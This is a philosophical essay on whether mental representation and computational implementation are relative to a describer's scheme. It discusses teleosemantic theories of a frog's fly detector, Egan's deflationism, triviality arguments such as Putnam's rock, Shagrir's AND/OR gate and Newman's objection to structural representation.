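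Karen Neander looks instead at how animals produce such states. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) describes her main evidence, which comes from toads. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond when something wormlike moves past, whether or not it is edible. They don't respond to food that doesn't look like a moving worm. Neander concludes that the cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus. By the same reasoning, a frog's detector represents a small dark moving thing, so when the frog snaps at a pellet, the detector has done what it evolved to do.

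Neander's approach also offers a way to tell green from Goodman's "grue". She points out that a grue detector would need a clock to switch it from green to blue at the right moment (Heemskerk 2025, *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*). An animal without such a clock detects green. We can draw this distinction without comparing the lengths of definitions, provided we accept that animals can represent only what they can discriminate.

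Shea rejects that requirement. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't food. If it represents them only as small, dark and moving, all its representations are correct, and these representations don't explain why it starves.

The opposite view seems strange when applied to Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimus. Kimus like the red of the setting sun, so at dusk they climb hills to see it. This saves them from the snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. No living kimu has ever met a snorf or could recognize one. Pietroski thinks kimus represent redness, while Shea accepts that, if they are simple enough, they represent the direction free of snorfs. Shea thinks we resist this answer because we imagine kimus consciously enjoying the sunset.

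Millikan and Neander can disagree about what R represents while accepting the same biological facts, including what sets off R, what the frog swallows and why its ancestors survived. R helped those ancestors survive because it responded to small dark moving things and these were usually food. "Detecting small dark moving things" and "detecting food" both describe something R was selected for, at different points in one causal chain. To assign R a single content, a theorist has to say which point matters.

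### Shea's task functions

Shea tries to find a principled way to choose. He starts with what the whole system achieves, which he calls its task functions. A result is a task function if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Producing it has helped to keep this behavior in place, through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by keeping the organism alive. For an artifact, a designer's intention can do instead.

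Catching flies qualifies. Frogs can catch them at many positions, and frogs that did so left more descendants.

Next, Shea asks how the state helps. R carries information about a condition if the condition is more probable when R is active than it is in general. Suppose there is a fly at a certain spot 1 percent of the time, but 60 percent of the time when R is active. R then carries information about flies at that spot, but also about food, small dark things and patterns on the retina, which become more probable too. Shea chooses the information whose role in explaining the task function is unmediated, meaning that the explanation doesn't depend on a further correlation. R's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains how frogs got fed without any addition, while its correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that small dark things are usually food.

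On Shea's account, R represents something "flyish" at a particular place. "Object worth eating" is too general, because frogs have other states for catching other prey. Even if frogs of some species have lived on just three kinds of fly, R doesn't represent "a fly of the first, second or third kind", because such a disjunction is a poor candidate for a cause. Here Shea relies on a difference between natural and unnatural properties, so anyone who doubts that the world has divisions of its own can raise the doubt again.

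Natural divisions don't always determine what is represented, however. Shea imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water. Almost all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the look and smell of the plants. If the frog represents whatever explains why these signs occur together, as some theories imply, then it represents the plant genus. Shea thinks it represents water, because a frog that spawned in a pool outside a pitcher plant would not have failed.

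"Flyish" is deliberately vague. Shea can't decide between the biological category of flies and the ecological category of nutritious flying objects, because both seem to explain the frog's success equally well. He therefore has an answer for the pellet in the table but not for the poisonous fly or the flying scrap of meat. He suggests that the frog's state may have both contents, or a single content that human languages have no exact words for. Either way, he sees nothing wrong with some indeterminacy in such a simple creature. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns, however, that anyone who accepts indeterminate contents here may have to accept them for many unconscious states of the human brain.

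Shea expects more complex systems to have more determinate contents. People and many animals have a rough sense of number, which they use to compare collections of objects, flashes of light and series of tones. A state used only to compare groups of objects might represent their number or their total surface area. But tones have no surface area, so a state that is also used to compare series of tones more plausibly represents number.

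Making a system more complex doesn't guarantee a single answer about what it represents, though. Shea describes an experiment in which an animal looks at a display of moving colored dots and sometimes has to respond to their color. One component of its brain may represent that most of the dots are red, or that red is the predominant color. Another may represent that the reward depends on the color of most dots, or on the predominant color. Either reading works, but only if it is used for both components. A change in what one represents makes up for a change in what the other represents, as with names and predicates under a permutation.

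### Swampman

Because task functions depend on the past, Shea also has to deal with Davidson's 1987 Swampman case. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the particles form an exact copy of a living man. Swampman walks and talks as the man does, but he has no evolutionary history, so according to the standard teleological theories his states have no functions and represent nothing. A frog formed this way would catch flies as well as any other frog, but its R would also represent nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to believe.

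Millikan answers that humans are a historical kind to which Swampman doesn't belong, so generalizations about us may not hold for him. Shea finds this incomplete. If Swampman fell off a cliff, generalizations about falling humans would apply to him, so we need a reason to think content, unlike falling, depends on history.

His own reason is that without a history nothing counts as success. He imagines two machines that come into existence by accident. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little too far to one side, so the objects glance off its hand. If whatever a machine does reliably counts as success, Misser succeeds whenever it misses, and an occasional catch is a failure. An accident that turned Catcher into Misser would then make it good at something else rather than damage it. If Catcher had a history of benefiting from catches, we would have a reason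 to say that the altered machine is making mistakes.

On Shea's view, the history that gives states their contents can be very short. Swampman's states would begin to acquire contents as soon as he learned from his first successes and failures. Shea does not deny that Swampman has conscious thoughts, because his theory covers only simpler states.

The example of the two machines gives good reason to think that something has to distinguish success from failure, and history can do this without anyone choosing a scheme. But history is less helpful for describing the success, because a history of catching flies is also a history of catching food and of catching fly stages.

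### Egan's deflationary account

Egan concludes that it is a mistake to look for a relation that determines content. She agrees that attributing content to the frog's state is justified only if the state tracks something. Nobody could reasonably interpret R as representing share prices, because R doesn't vary with them. But several candidates meet this condition, so she lets the explainer's purposes decide between them.

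Egan still holds that vehicles, the physical states that do the representing, are as real as anything else in a well-confirmed science. She compares them to genes. Molecular biologists group physical structures as genes by what they cause, ignoring many of their chemical details, and neuroscientists can group neural states in the same way.

Egan's "theory proper" then describes these vehicles mathematically. Her favorite example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of an image, smooths out the noise and calculates how the intensity changes from place to place. The function it computes is called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The same function could be useful in a hearing system that took in sound waves, so the mathematical description doesn't mention edges or anything else visible.

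The theory proper also specifies the steps of the computation and the structures that carry them out. Its ecological component consists of facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as the fact that sharp changes in light intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. According to Egan, all this is enough to explain how the animal finds edges. If a scientist adds that some state represents an edge, that is a useful gloss but not part of the explanation.

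A gloss such as "represents an edge" connects the mathematics to what scientists set out to explain, which is how animals see. It helps them track how events outside the animal affect its internal states, and it lets them classify some runs of the process as accurate and others as mistakes. Early in a project, when nobody knows the mechanism, talk of an "edge detector" can stand in for a theory that doesn't yet exist.

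Heemskerk illustrates the view with a state in the fusiform gyrus, a brain region involved in recognizing faces. A scientist may say that the state represents a face. But its activity also varies with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line, so the scientist could have named either of these instead. On Egan's view, "face" is preferable because readers want to know how people recognize faces, and can see from the word why the research matters.

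The philosopher William Bechtel objects that this misdescribes neuroscience. Researchers who study the place cells in a rat's brain, he says, are trying to discover what the cells represent, and they would find their work hard to understand if content were only a gloss. Egan replies that they are discovering which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing affects what the rat does next. Once they know this, she says, there is nothing further to find out about what the cells represent. Coelho Mollo (2017) agrees with her in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, arguing that scientists' talk of representations doesn't show that such talk explains anything.

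### Is "unmediated" a fact about frogs?

Egan accuses Shea of relying on the theorist's purposes without admitting it. She lists three claims about what causes R to fire: the presence of a fly, of a small dark moving thing, or of a nutritious flying object. All three causal relations are objective, and in her view none is more direct than the others. The third gives the neatest explanation, which matters to the theorist and not the frog, and it does so only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients.

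In his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers that an object's being black doesn't cause a frog to survive, though it may be a sign of something that does. Similarly, an object's volume may be a sign of its mass, but its mass tips the scales. He grants that unmediated explanations are easier to follow, but says this isn't what makes them unmediated. In the same way, long texts are harder to explain than short ones, but a text's length depends on how many words it has, not on how hard it is to explain.

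Egan and Shea are partly answering different questions. Egan's three claims are about what makes R fire, and Shea's answer is about what kept frogs alive. Shea is right that flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious. But the same style of argument gives a different answer to Egan's question. A fly makes R fire by being small, dark and moving, not by being nutritious, since the frog can't taste the fly before catching it. Facts about causes settle both questions regardless of anyone's interests, but they don't settle which of the two we are asking when we ask what R represents.

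Shea asks about survival because he wants contents to explain why behavior succeeds or fails. He thinks that robust behavior, a history of benefits and useful internal correlations form a real cluster in nature, and that this is why explanations in terms of representation work. If he is right, the choice isn't merely a matter of taste, much as Lewis thought the choice between green and grue isn't. Egan replies that we can describe the whole cluster without using the word "represents". Even Shea doesn't insist on the flyish answer for real frogs. He notes that an early visual signal usually serves several purposes, which would favor "little black thing".

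### Does neuroscience need content?

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for what belongs to the theory proper and argues that content sometimes meets them. To belong, content must help scientists tell one kind of state from another, and a change in content must change what the system does or how. Egan thinks only the mathematical function meets these standards.

His counterexample is a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and calculated the 25 dimensions of shape that accounted for most of the variation. The first dimension combined hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 dimensions described appearance, such as skin texture and color. Each face could then be described by a list of 50 numbers.

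Chang and Tsao also described each cell they recorded with 50 numbers, one for how strongly it responded to each dimension. They found that they could model a cell's response as a dot product, multiplying each number for the face by the matching number for the cell and adding up the results. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that since both kinds compute a dot product, the researchers must be telling them apart by their content.

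Egan could say that facts about what a cell responds to already belong to the ecological component. Heemskerk thinks this component is too crude, because it consists of correlations, and faces correlate with hands as well as with shapes. He narrows the candidates by asking what the brain itself can encode and decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds into respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter could tell the two colors apart from the recording, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so the difference isn't part of the content. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from the responses of about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes them in the same way.

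Heemskerk concedes to Egan that describing these cells as representing faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao defined shape precisely but never defined a face.

Even the technical dimensions come from a scheme. Suppose, to simplify, that a face scores 3 for shape and 1 for appearance, and that a cell responds only to shape, so its response is 3. We could also describe the face by the sum of its scores, 4, and the difference between them, 2. The cell now seems to be averaging two quantities, and its response is still (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. Both descriptions fit this cell, but the original is favored by a fact about monkeys, which is that many of their cells respond mainly to shape or mainly to appearance. This fact gives less support to the particular 25 dimensions of shape, which depend on the landmarks and photographs the researchers used.

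### Can Egan keep the vehicles?

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object to Egan's account on different grounds. They argue that if scientists can't identify vehicles without assigning content, it is arbitrary to include the vehicles in the theory and leave the content out. Neuroscientists, they point out, look for activity that correlates with something they have chosen to study, such as a feature of an image, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. Later results may lead them to revise both the content and the vehicle, for instance by moving from single cells to whole populations.

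In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that Mace and Roskies have confused content with the things that help determine it. She says the correlation between a cell and a feature of an image is objective and belongs in the theory, but whether it is enough to fix a content is in dispute. She also denies that something is part of a theory just because it helped scientists find the theory.

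That is a fair distinction, since a wrong guess can lead to a correct theory. It would help her less if there were no fact about where one vehicle ends and another begins until somebody chose what to correlate the vehicles with. Egan has conceded something close to this about correlations. In the discussion of her *Brains Blog* precis, a reader asked how scientists can pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the state. She answered that they start from an ability they want to explain, and that "explanatory relevance is, in part, a pragmatic notion." If so, scientists' purposes influence which correlations go into the theory proper as well as the gloss, though whether those correlations hold is still an objective matter.

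The mathematical part of the account also has problems. Egan says that the states of an adding machine represent numbers, and that this mathematical content, unlike "fly" or "edge", is essential to describing the computation. Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that such contents aren't determinate or naturalistic either, and that in at least one empirical case they can't play the explanatory role Egan gives them. One reason to doubt that they are determinate is that if we can interpret a machine's states as 2, 3 and 5, we can also interpret them as 4, 6 and 10, and the machine still adds. Coelho Mollo, who otherwise defends Egan, recommends dropping mathematical contents altogether.

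In her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan compares the contents of mental representations to measurements. An object with a mass of seven grams has no special connection to the number seven, which only labels its mass on one scale. In a review of the book, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) asks whether something like this deserves to be called content. Orlandi also doubts that the comparison works for beliefs, which Egan treats in a similar way. Choosing which belief to ascribe to someone is not arbitrary in the way that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is, and it is unclear what would count as a change of scale for beliefs.

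Orlandi's main objection is that although we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends entirely on what we want to explain. Some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. Orlandi also questions Egan's claim that the same kind of state could have had a different content. A barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Likewise, states in a visual system and a hearing system might compute the same function without being states of the same kind. Treating them as the same kind already assumes that content doesn't matter.

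The objection is most effective against the strong reading of the theory-relativity thesis, on which there is no fact about what is represented apart from a scheme. All three candidates in the table imply that the frog is right about a healthy fly and mistaken after a blow to the head. Those verdicts don't vary with the theorist's purposes, even if the verdict on the pellet does. Egan could reply that a list of agreed verdicts isn't yet a content, because it leaves out what R represents the fly as, though it is unclear whether a frog represents a fly *as* anything.

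## Whether a system's internal states are themselves relative to a description

All sides in the dispute about the frog assumed that there is a state, R, to disagree about. Egan, who treats content as a gloss, still holds that vehicles are as real as genes. But picking out a vehicle also involves grouping physical conditions. A frog's brain is probably never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so anyone who says R occurred both yesterday and today is counting two different conditions as one state. If nothing in the frog favors that grouping over others, the theory-relativity thesis applies to vehicles as well as to their contents.

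Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that what an internal state represents depends partly on which procedure the state belongs to. Loose standards for saying which procedure a system carries out will therefore allow too many claims about what the system represents.

### The simple mapping account

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation it carries out. The most basic theory of this relation is the simple mapping account. On this account, as Curtis-Trudel explains in *Computation in Context*, a system implements a computation if we can group its physical states into types and pair those types with the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the formal ones. If the computation goes from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a physical state paired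 with A, it must go into one paired with B.

The account doesn't mention what the system is made of, so a human, a Martian and a robot could all implement the same computation. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, notes that this appeals to people who want a single computational theory of every kind of mind. The account also counts a great many systems as computing that nobody had thought of as computers.

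### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

Putnam's main physical premise is that a rock never returns to exactly the same total state, because changing electromagnetic and gravitational signals keep reaching it. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the ranges of physical states a rock passes through in four successive minutes. Suppose one automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and another starts in A, moves to B and stays there.

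| Minute | State of the rock | Alternating automaton | Automaton that stays in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | A | A |
| 2 | r₂ | B | B |
| 3 | r₃ | A | B |
| 4 | r₄ | B | B |

To match the alternating automaton, we count "r₁ or r₃" as one physical state and "r₂ or r₄" as another. The rock then goes back and forth between them, as the automaton does between A and B. To match the other automaton, we leave r₁ on its own and group the remaining three. We could do the same for any automaton and any length of time, since we only need the rock to have enough distinct states. This is essentially the permutation technique again.

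The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, remarks that a skeptic could ask Searle to prove that such a pattern exists. Putnam's argument is stronger because it gives a method for constructing one.

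Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't implement automata that need particular inputs and outputs, since it lacks them. But he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs, whatever goes on inside the system. If so, two systems that behave alike can't differ in what they compute, and a theory that identifies minds with computations becomes a form of behaviorism.

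The state "r₁ or r₃" may be no more a real state of the rock than grue is a real color, but the "or" alone doesn't show this. Sprevak points out that the states of ordinary computers are disjunctions too, because signals in quite different places inside the machine can count as the same state.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects instead that Putnam matched the rock to only one run of the automaton, whereas an automaton is a set of rules about what would happen in any of its states. If the sun had been slightly hotter in the second minute, the rock might never have entered r₂, and Putnam's grouping doesn't specify what would have followed. To implement a rule that takes the automaton from C to D, the rock must have a physical state corresponding to C from which it would go into a state corresponding to D, even if this run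 never reached C. Similarly, a calculator must be able to give the right answers to sums that nobody has entered.

Chalmers then shows that these demands are easier to meet than they look. Suppose the system contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Strapping a wristwatch to the rock would provide the clock, and a movable marker could be the dial. Take an automaton whose rules are A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. We can pair each combination of clock and dial with one of its states:

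| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

If the dial is at 1, the system alternates between A and B. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D and then to A, as the rules require. Chalmers concedes that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, as long as the clock doesn't run out. He thinks the problem lies with these automata, which are more like wind-up toys than minds because they can only follow a fixed sequence of states that eventually loops.

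Inputs allow the track to branch, but they don't fully solve the problem. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 for every number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If the first machine is given a dial and a device that records all its inputs, each possible record can stand for whatever state the second machine would have reached by then, so the first machine is also testing for primes by the definition so far.

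Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several parts, which he calls combinatorial state automata. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. A very small example has two parts, each with the value 0 or 1, that swap values at every step:

00 → 00, 01 → 10, 10 → 01, 11 → 11.

After watching the two halves of a rock, we could label their states so that what we saw fit a rule such as "if the left half is in state 1 and the right half is in state 0, the labels swap." But for the rock to follow that rule, the labels would have to swap whenever any left-half state labeled 1 was combined with any right-half state labeled 0, including pairings we never observed, and we have no reason to expect that of a rock.

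A system would still pass the test if each of its parts kept a complete record of every other part. With three parts, the records would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers thinks that even such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, and he admits that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it. He considers the problem solved for systems that could actually exist, so Searle's wall almost certainly isn't running WordStar.

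*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) starts from the premise that any physical system can be interpreted as carrying out a given computation over a finite period, and concludes that computation is an observer-dependent description. Chalmers could grant that premise, because on his account matching a computation to one stretch of a system's history isn't enough for the system to implement it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sides with him and requires that intervening on a system's mechanisms systematically change its later states.

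### Sprevak's objections

Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account isn't general enough, leaves the mapping unexplained and doesn't keep out the trivial cases.

The complaint about generality concerns Chalmers's claim that we can translate every other kind of computing machine into a combinatorial state automaton. A Turing machine has a tape, whose squares hold data, and a head, which controls what happens to the data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head must pass over every square in between. The translation lists the head and the squares together and lets any item depend directly on any other, so a physical system could fit the translation without working like a Turing machine. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that implementation is relative to an observer, because the difference between a head and a tape may be as physical as anything else in the machine.

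Sprevak also asks what a mapping between physical and abstract states consists in. If mappings depend on minds, so does implementation. He acknowledges that this worry applies well beyond computing but denies that this makes it harmless. Still, the worry gives us no reason to think that a laptop's program is any more mind-dependent than its temperature, which we also state by mapping physical conditions to numbers.

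His most important objection is that Chalmers's whole defense depends on requiring an automaton's parts to be physically independent. We can write the state of a two-part automaton as a single number, for example by turning the values 1 and 2 into 2¹ × 3² = 18. This gives an ordinary automaton with the same transitions, and Chalmers has conceded that ordinary automata are too easy to implement. Only the independence requirement keeps the two-part automaton from being too easy to implement as well. Chalmers explains independence as occupying separate regions of space, but this excludes real computers that keep several values in one place by using different frequencies, as AM radio does.

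Sprevak thinks the requirement is also too permissive. If we divide a rock into adjoining regions, then by Putnam's argument each region implements any automaton we like. We can treat whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs, so the whole rock implements any combination of automata. This argument is less convincing, because Sprevak says it would not be hard to extend the construction to transitions that didn't occur but doesn't show how, and Chalmers's calculation suggests that the regions would have to store an enormous amount of information about one another.

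Sprevak thinks we should decide which parts are independent by looking at what they represent. This would be a large concession to the theory-relativity thesis, because if we need to know what a system represents before we can identify its vehicles, any relativity in the contents carries over to the vehicles. Mace and Roskies raised a similar problem for Egan.

### Does the mapping do the computing?

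Another way to exclude the trivial cases is to ask how much work it takes to use them. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move from the waterfall, we would have to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and translate its final state back into a good move. Aaronson conjectures that any program that plays chess with the help of a waterfall could play equally well without it, using about the same time and memory, which would mean that the translation does all the computation needed to choose the moves.

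David Manheim makes the same point more simply in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. We can pair the steps of any program with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but nobody would say that the numbers had computed anything, because we have to run the program to find out what to pair with each number.

The complexity test depends on whether a short procedure for translating a system's states exists, even if nobody has written it down. One of Manheim's readers objected that the mapping has no effect on the system, since the popcorn moves as it does whether or not anyone draws up a table, and brains presumably computed things long before anyone mapped their states. The test is consistent with both points, because if a short procedure exists for brains today, it also existed for brains a million years ago.

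Aaronson anticipates a better objection in a footnote. His argument assumes a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states, because an unreasonable one could have the chess moves written into it. He replies that any talk of computational problems involves such an assumption. The same difficulty arose in ranking green above grue. In practice, the choice of encoding hardly matters for waterfalls, since every encoding anyone would seriously propose leads to the same conclusion. It matters more when a device has two equally simple translations.

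### One device, two computations

Some cases of this kind are harmless. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the circuit computes AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, it computes OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Swapping every 0 and 1 turns either description into the other, much as a formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit.

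Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, constructs a harder case. He accepts that rocks don't implement complicated automata, and describes a gate that responds differently to three ranges of voltage. We can call 0 to 2.5 volts low, 2.5 to 5 volts middle, and 5 to 10 volts high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case:

| | Low | Middle | High |
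|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Middle | Middle |
| **Middle** | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| **High** | Middle | Middle | High |

To describe this gate in terms of 0 and 1, we have to put the middle range with one of its neighbors:

| Inputs | Output if only high counts as 1 | Output if middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
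| **Function** | AND | OR |

Suppose the inputs are 3 volts and 7 volts, and the output is 4 volts. On the AND grouping, the gate receives 0 and 1 and outputs 0, while on the OR grouping it receives 1 and 1 and outputs 1.

Chalmers's conditions don't exclude either description. Both hold for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur, and both use an unbroken range of a single physical quantity. The complexity test doesn't distinguish them, because each requires only comparing a voltage with a threshold. We also can't convert one description into the other. Someone who knows only that the output is 0 on the AND grouping can't tell whether the voltage is low or middle, and so can't tell whether the output is 0 or 1 on the OR grouping.

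Shagrir extends this to larger machines. He describes a second gate that computes AND on both groupings. If we connect four gates in a row, alternating the two kinds, the row computes AND four times on one grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He infers that, if computing is what gives a machine a mind, a machine complex enough to have one could also implement another automaton of the same complexity, and so might have two minds.

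This is probably too hasty, because not every pair of functions can share a gate. Shagrir describes a gate that is supposed to compute XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) if only high counts as 1, and NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) if middle counts as 1 too. If one input is middle and the other is high, XOR requires a high output because the inputs count as 0 and 1, while NAND requires a low output because they count as 1 and 1, so no gate can compute both. Nor can a gate compute NOT on both groupings, because a middle input would require a high output on one and a low output on the other. Most useful circuits need something like NOT, so anyone who builds a computer with these two groupings has much less freedom in choosing the second computation than the row of four gates suggests.

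### Choosing between the groupings

Matthias Scheutz proposed starting from the states recognized by an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and looking for the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure at that level. For Shagrir's gate, this is the three-valued table, which implies both the AND table and the OR table, so AND and OR are correct but partial descriptions of the gate. Shagrir agrees that the gate has this fuller description, but denies that it determines which computation matters for having a mind. He says that if only the fullest description counted, a woman would no longer have a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

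Gualtiero Piccinini chooses between the groupings by looking at what the device is connected to. If voltages above 2.5 make an arm move and lower ones leave it still, the OR grouping fits what the gate does for the rest of the system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes a system that computes AND or OR depending on what uses its output. Shagrir replies to Piccinini that the arm might move slightly at middle voltages and a lot at high ones, and we would have to decide whether a slight movement counts as moving. Specifying the movements physically would avoid that decision, but then a robot with metal arms could never compute the same thing as a person.

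Curtis-Trudel says that a system implements a computation only relative to a labeling scheme, which groups the system's states and assigns values to them, and he doesn't look for a single right grouping. He compares implementation to counting. Gottlob Frege observed that if someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, we can't answer until we know whether to count cards or packs. Once we know, the answer is a matter of fact, 52 for cards and 1 for packs. Curtis-Trudel can even allow that a rock implements every automaton under some scheme, because none of those schemes helps anyone understand rocks. Engineers and neuroscientists have good reasons to prefer particular schemes, and once they have chosen one, they can discover that they were wrong about what a system computes.

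This is the middle reading of the theory-relativity thesis, applied to computation, because only the user's purposes determine which scheme to use. Curtis-Trudel leaves open whether some schemes also match real divisions in the world.

Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, thinks it is a mistake to try to define implementation in other terms. He says a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it, and the content of that description depends on how scientists and engineers use the model. In his example, an architect orders an elevator with a particular control program, and the engineer delivers a box that never leaves the ground floor. Pressing "up" turns a red light off, and pressing "down" turns it on. The box's states follow exactly the pattern in the program, but the architect fires the engineer because the program's states include being on the second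 floor.

Searle's wall has no doors and can't travel between floors, so it doesn't implement the elevator program either. But Rescorla excludes the wall by specifying the program's states in terms of doors and floors, which already belong to a scheme. For programs whose states are defined only by their relations to one another, he needs conditions like Chalmers's, and he grants that nobody has definitively answered every triviality argument. He compares implementing a program to following a recipe. The words "add salt" have meaning only because of how people use them, but whether a cook has added salt is objective. This is a good defense of the weak reading, on which we need some scheme to describe a computation, but it doesn't determine which of two schemes to use for Shagrir's gate.

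The choice of grouping can affect content. Suppose a mechanical frog has a gate of this kind between its two detectors and its tongue, and an output of 1 represents a fly. A drifting leaf produces 4 volts. On the AND grouping, the output is 0 and the frog is right that there is no fly, but on the OR grouping, the output is 1 and the frog is mistaken. These are the kind of rivals premise 2 needs, and they arise before we ask whether 1 means "fly" or "food".

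If the tongue shoots out only above 5 volts, and the gate controls nothing else, there is a good reason to choose the AND grouping, regardless of the describer's interests. But the gate's output might also go to the frog's legs, which brace for a jump above 2.5 volts. Then 4 volts counts as 0 for the tongue and 1 for the legs. What the gate computes would still be relative, but to a part of the frog rather than to a theorist's choice of scheme.

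## Whether a pattern of relations can fix content

To refute premise 3, its opponents need something that selects one scheme over its rivals. Besides natural divisions, causes and functions, the relations among a system's internal states might do this. The pattern of dots on a map, for example, seems to make it a map of one town and not of another. If a system represents whatever has the same structure as its internal states, nobody needs to supply a scheme from outside. This won't help with the frog's R, which is either on or off and so has hardly any structure, but most brains and neural networks have far more.

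### Structural representation

Suppose a tourist map shows the station, the river and the bakery as three dots in a column. If we pair each dot with its place, one dot is above another exactly when the first place is north of the second. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, calls this a structural correspondence. It requires a set of vehicles v₁, v₂, … with a relation V between them, a set of things in the world with a relation H between them, and a function f that takes the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair,

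V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On the map, V is the relation "is above" and H is the relation "is north of". The dots don't have to look like what they stand for. This makes the idea attractive to people who study brains, because neurons don't look like what they represent.

Artiga defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses such a correspondence to accomplish a task. On a more ambitious view, the correspondence alone fixes what the vehicles represent.

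### Newman's objection

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell held a similar view about knowledge. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that we know only the structure of the world we don't perceive. If we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that the stimuli reaching our ears form a series, but not what the stimuli are like in themselves.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Newman (1928) objected that Russell's view leaves us knowing almost nothing. On that view, we can say only that the world has a certain structure, W, under some relation R. But any collection of things with the right number of members has structure W under some relation.

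We can prove this for four items. Let W be a pattern of four dots in which the only lines join dot 1 to dots 2, 3 and 4. Take any four objects, such as a spoon, the Moon, the Danube and Napoleon's hat.

1. Pair dot 1 with the spoon, dot 2 with the Moon, dot 3 with the Danube and dot 4 with the hat.
2. Let R hold between two objects exactly when a line joins their dots.

R then holds only between the spoon and each of the other objects, so the four objects have the structure W under R. Step 2 assumes only that any set of pairs counts as a relation, which was Russell's own definition.

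The proof works for any four objects and any pattern. Four dots form six pairs, and each pair either has a line or doesn't, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to draw the lines. Each way matches some relation among the spoon, the Moon, the Danube and the hat. So someone who learns that these objects have the structure W under some relation or other learns only that there are four of them. The same method works for larger collections.

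Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, stress that Newman's objection still applies after we have settled which objects a theory describes, for example that it is about physical events and not numbers. They also see Putnam's model-theoretic argument, presented almost fifty years later, as essentially a rediscovery of Newman's, although Putnam started from a consistent set of sentences rather than directly from a structure.

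Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the published letter omits a "not", and that restoring it changes our picture of how Russell understood Newman's challenge.

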